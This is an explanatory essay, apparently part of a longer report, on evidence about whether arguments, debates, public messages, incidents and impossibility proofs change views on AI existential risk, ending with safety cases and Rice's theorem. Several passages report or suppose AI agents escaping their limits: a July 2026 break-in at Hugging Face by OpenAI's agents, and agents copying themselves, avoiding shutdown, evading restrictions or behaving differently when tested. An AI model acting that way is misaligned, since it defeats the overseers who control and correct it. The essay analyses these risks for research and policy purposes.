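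Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some complained that their passage extrapolated a trend from a graph or offered drama instead of evidence.

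Field takes the lack of change in opinion as a sign of firm worldviews and possibly defensiveness. A simpler explanation is that the study was small and the passages took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference only if it is larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, and few short texts have so large an effect.

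*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but one extra group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included this group to check whether a single reading session can produce a change that their survey would detect. A similar check would help other studies of persuasion, because without one it is hard to tell whether an argument failed to persuade people or the survey could not measure the change.

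### Months of structured argument

Few people changed their minds during the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even among the most active participants. They had four months, whereas short readings may give people too little time, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. The 169 participants were specialists in various threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, with the widest disagreement over AI.

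The peer-reviewed report *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this, strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

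Participants also blamed the format. In the discussion under the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the topic in the meantime. Another had wanted to discuss disagreements on calls, because comment threads seemed unsuited to such complicated subjects. Just over half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A second project, in April and May 2023, removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

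| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

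The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times theirs at the end. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments they heard during the project. There were only 22 participants. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the worried group were recommended by people in effective altruism or at the project's funder, so we can infer little about anyone else from the exact medians. But the project is good evidence that explaining the case properly does not always persuade informed sceptics.

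The forecasts in the table also show that both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a considerable chance of severe harm in the next thousand years. They disagreed about how fast AI would become far more capable than people, how often AIs would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A proof that no procedure can verify every program does not settle any of these questions, so a sceptic could accept it without changing a forecast.

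#### Distrust of long arguments

The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. One reader of the results suggested that the worried group had to rely on these arguments, because someone who says the future will be unlike the past has to explain why, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that this does not make the explanations more reliable, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

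The sceptics have good reason to distrust forecasts, but they would have none to distrust the halting theorem, which has been proved. A superforecaster who dismisses an advocate's whole case as speculation has not separated the proof from the forecast of how AI will develop.

A good forecasting record does not settle who is right about long-term risk either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July of that year. But across all the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally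 accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no relationship with their views on long-term risk.

#### Changes during 2025 and 2026

A more recent survey found that forecasters had changed their views of AI without anyone trying to persuade them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

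In the nine months from mid-2025 to spring 2026, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

This panel forecast the size of AI's effect, not the chance of catastrophe, and nobody randomly assigned people to follow the news, so it is only weak evidence that events in AI changed minds when months of argument had not. Experts can expect an enormous effect and welcome it, and 57.5% of them, along with 69.8% of superforecasters, predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Still, superforecasters do revise their views of AI, so stubbornness alone probably doesn't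 explain why they didn't change their views in the earlier projects.

### Audiences at debates and talks

Public debates offer a quicker measure of persuasion. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most voters still disagreed with them.

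These totals do not show how many people changed their minds. If the same people voted both times, 3% might have switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and nobody to the other. Or 36% might have switched one way and 33% the other, so that over two-thirds of the audience changed sides. Some people may also vote in only one of the two polls, and supporters who know the scoring rule can help their side by voting against it at the start. Even a perfect count would only measure opinion on whether AI is an existential threat, and people who think AI is dangerous but controllable could vote for that motion along with people who think control is impossible.

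*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) avoided the problem with totals by matching each person's answers from before and after the event. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

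| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Overall, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was an increase of only one range out of the seven the survey offered. The average rose by about six points.

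The pattern fits the other studies. Newcomers moved most, and people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that, if it is real, experts may have responded to points Kestin raised in the conversation, such as whether language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. In that case, advocates who want to persuade experts would need a good answer to a specific objection more than a better summary of the case.

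There was no comparison group, and attendees had chosen an event with an alarming title. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the report. Nobody asked them again later, so the change may not have lasted. Their confidence in their estimates also rose, especially among those who had known little, although an hour's discussion provides little basis for confidence about human extinction.

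### Messages for the public

Tests with the general public are larger but have even less to do with theorems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

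If this is right, an impossibility proof is a poor way to start a public campaign, since few people can connect a theorem about arbitrary programs to their own lives. But an effective campaign message may not give people a reason to believe the theorem. For example, someone who supports regulation because they fear for their job has not learned anything about whether AI can be verified.

In the experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote a story with an AI about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives, and the researchers compared this with reading a fixed story. They found that personal stories can make distant risks feel closer, but warn that focusing on one person's experience may leave attitudes to the wider system unchanged. They also acknowledge that the same technology can be used to manipulate people. A vivid story about an AI escaping its controls might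 make readers feel that control is hopeless without giving them any better evidence that it is.

An earlier Rethink Priorities survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, examined why some Americans rejected a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 8.8% said that AI would be under our control, so even a completely convincing proof that control is impossible would directly address the objection of only about one in eleven.

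Small tests of messages can also give confusing results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* began as a casual survey to test whether the arguments its two organisers found weakest would also fail with the American public. The results confused the organisers enough that they ran four versions.

None of these experiments compares how well a theorem, an analogy and a report of a real incident persuade readers, which is the comparison that would help advocates most. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a message that persuades 55% of readers and one that persuades 50%, researchers would need about 1,560 people per message, or nearly 4,700 for all three. They should also ask readers separately whether the theorem is true and whether it applies to real AI systems, since a reader might accept only the first.

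### Whether incidents persuade more than proofs

Several groups of sceptics have said they want empirical evidence. Participants in the reading study asked for it, and some of the researchers Gates interviewed said they would need examples of the problem in current systems before working on alignment. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would change their views if real demonstrations confirmed those arguments. One of the strongest tests they and the worried group identified was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

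People are not always persuaded by the evidence they say would persuade them. In some well-known cases, experts changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said in 2023 that he had expected AI more intelligent than people to be at least 30 years away, but no longer thought so after being impressed by recent language models' abilities. Bengio described a similar change after the release of ChatGPT. Both were responding to AI's abilities more than to a failure of control, and neither claimed that control was impossible.

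The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the demonstrations that sceptics asked for. Real systems acted outside their intended limits, and people can see that something went wrong without understanding the halting problem. To measure the break-in's effect on opinion, a pollster would have to survey the same people before and after it, and separate its effect from that of other AI events that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey closed in May, so it can provide a baseline but no evidence of the effect.

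Even a striking incident might move sceptics less than advocates hope. In the 2023 project, one of the best tests was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups by 2030. This figure is an average over possible results, so a positive result could have a larger effect. But a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and raised it tenfold after a demonstration would still be at only 1.2%, far below the other group's 20%. The institute also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. An incident may therefore persuade some people indirectly, after respected colleagues have reacted to it.

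#### What a failure can prove

Write S(d, r) for the statement that an AI system built to design d stays within its limits on occasion r. The three claims in the debate are then:

- Design d is safe: S(d, r) is true for every r.
- A failure has happened: S(d, r) is false for one particular d and one particular r.
- Safety is impossible: for every d, there is some r for which S(d, r) is false.

A single failure shows that a design is unsafe, but it doesn't prove that a safe design is impossible, because the impossibility claim covers every design, including those nobody has tried. Years without a failure wouldn't refute that claim either, since one could still happen later. To refute it, somebody would have to show that one design always stays within its limits.

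A failure can be evidence without being proof. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a company's safeguards are adequate, and thinks a serious breach has a 1% chance of happening if they are and a 30% chance if they are not. After a breach, they should be about 97% confident that the safeguards were inadequate. Suppose they are also 50% confident that controlling advanced AI is impossible rather than merely difficult. If they expected early systems to suffer a breach with 90% probability if control was merely difficult, and with certainty if it was impossible, the breach should raise their confidence in impossibility to only about 53%.

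These probabilities are invented, but the two conclusions would still differ under most reasonable choices. Failures are common while engineers are learning to build something, whether or not they eventually succeed. So Yampolskiy could treat the Hugging Face attack as confirmation of what he had long predicted, while a sceptic could treat it as a reason to build better isolation.

Incidents are more useful for testing the premises that connect a theorem with real systems, such as assumptions about how often AI agents seek ways around their restrictions. If investigators find that agents do this repeatedly without being told to, a sceptic can no longer assume that the difficult cases are rare or that only a human attacker would produce them. The investigators would have to publish how the agents behaved across many runs, including the uneventful ones, because a single dramatic case is little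 evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

### Safety cases and absolute guarantees

Engineers in other industries often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They rarely claim that nothing can go wrong. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how developers could write them for advanced AI.

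This standard is quite different from the one that Rice's theorem makes unattainable.

| | Checker excluded by Rice's theorem | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every program | One system in a stated setting |
| Required result | The correct answer every time | Good evidence that the risk is below an agreed level |
| If the question is too hard | It must still answer | Nobody approves the system |
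| If circumstances change | The answer covers every input already | Engineers must review the argument |

A safety case can succeed even when an impossibility theorem is true. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance that an AI agent will try to leave its test environment during a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will get out if it tries. The chance of an escape that year is then 1 in 100,000. Reviewers can question each number and decide whether the result is low enough. If an incident shows that half of escape attempts succeed, the estimate rises to 1 in 200, and the safety case fails until the engineers improve the environment or find other evidence.

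Advocates can fairly object that these estimates will be hard to obtain for a superintelligence. Engineers know how often valves and pumps fail because they have used many of them, but nobody has operated a superintelligent system. An AI might also behave differently when it detects a test, so even a long series of successful tests would be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Both objections concern the quality of the evidence, and better evidence could in principle answer them.

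A written safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's authors had treated the work largely as documentation, and had missed the danger partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A reviewer of an AI safety case would likewise have to guard against assuming that a system is safe because it has caused no serious accident so far.

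Impossibility theorems can help reviewers assess a developer's safety argument. If the argument relies on software that correctly classifies as safe or unsafe every program an AI agent might write, a reviewer can reject it by citing Rice's theorem, without waiting for an accident. The developer could reply by restricting the agent to programs that a checker can prove safe, and the reviewer would then ask for evidence that the agent cannot run anything else.
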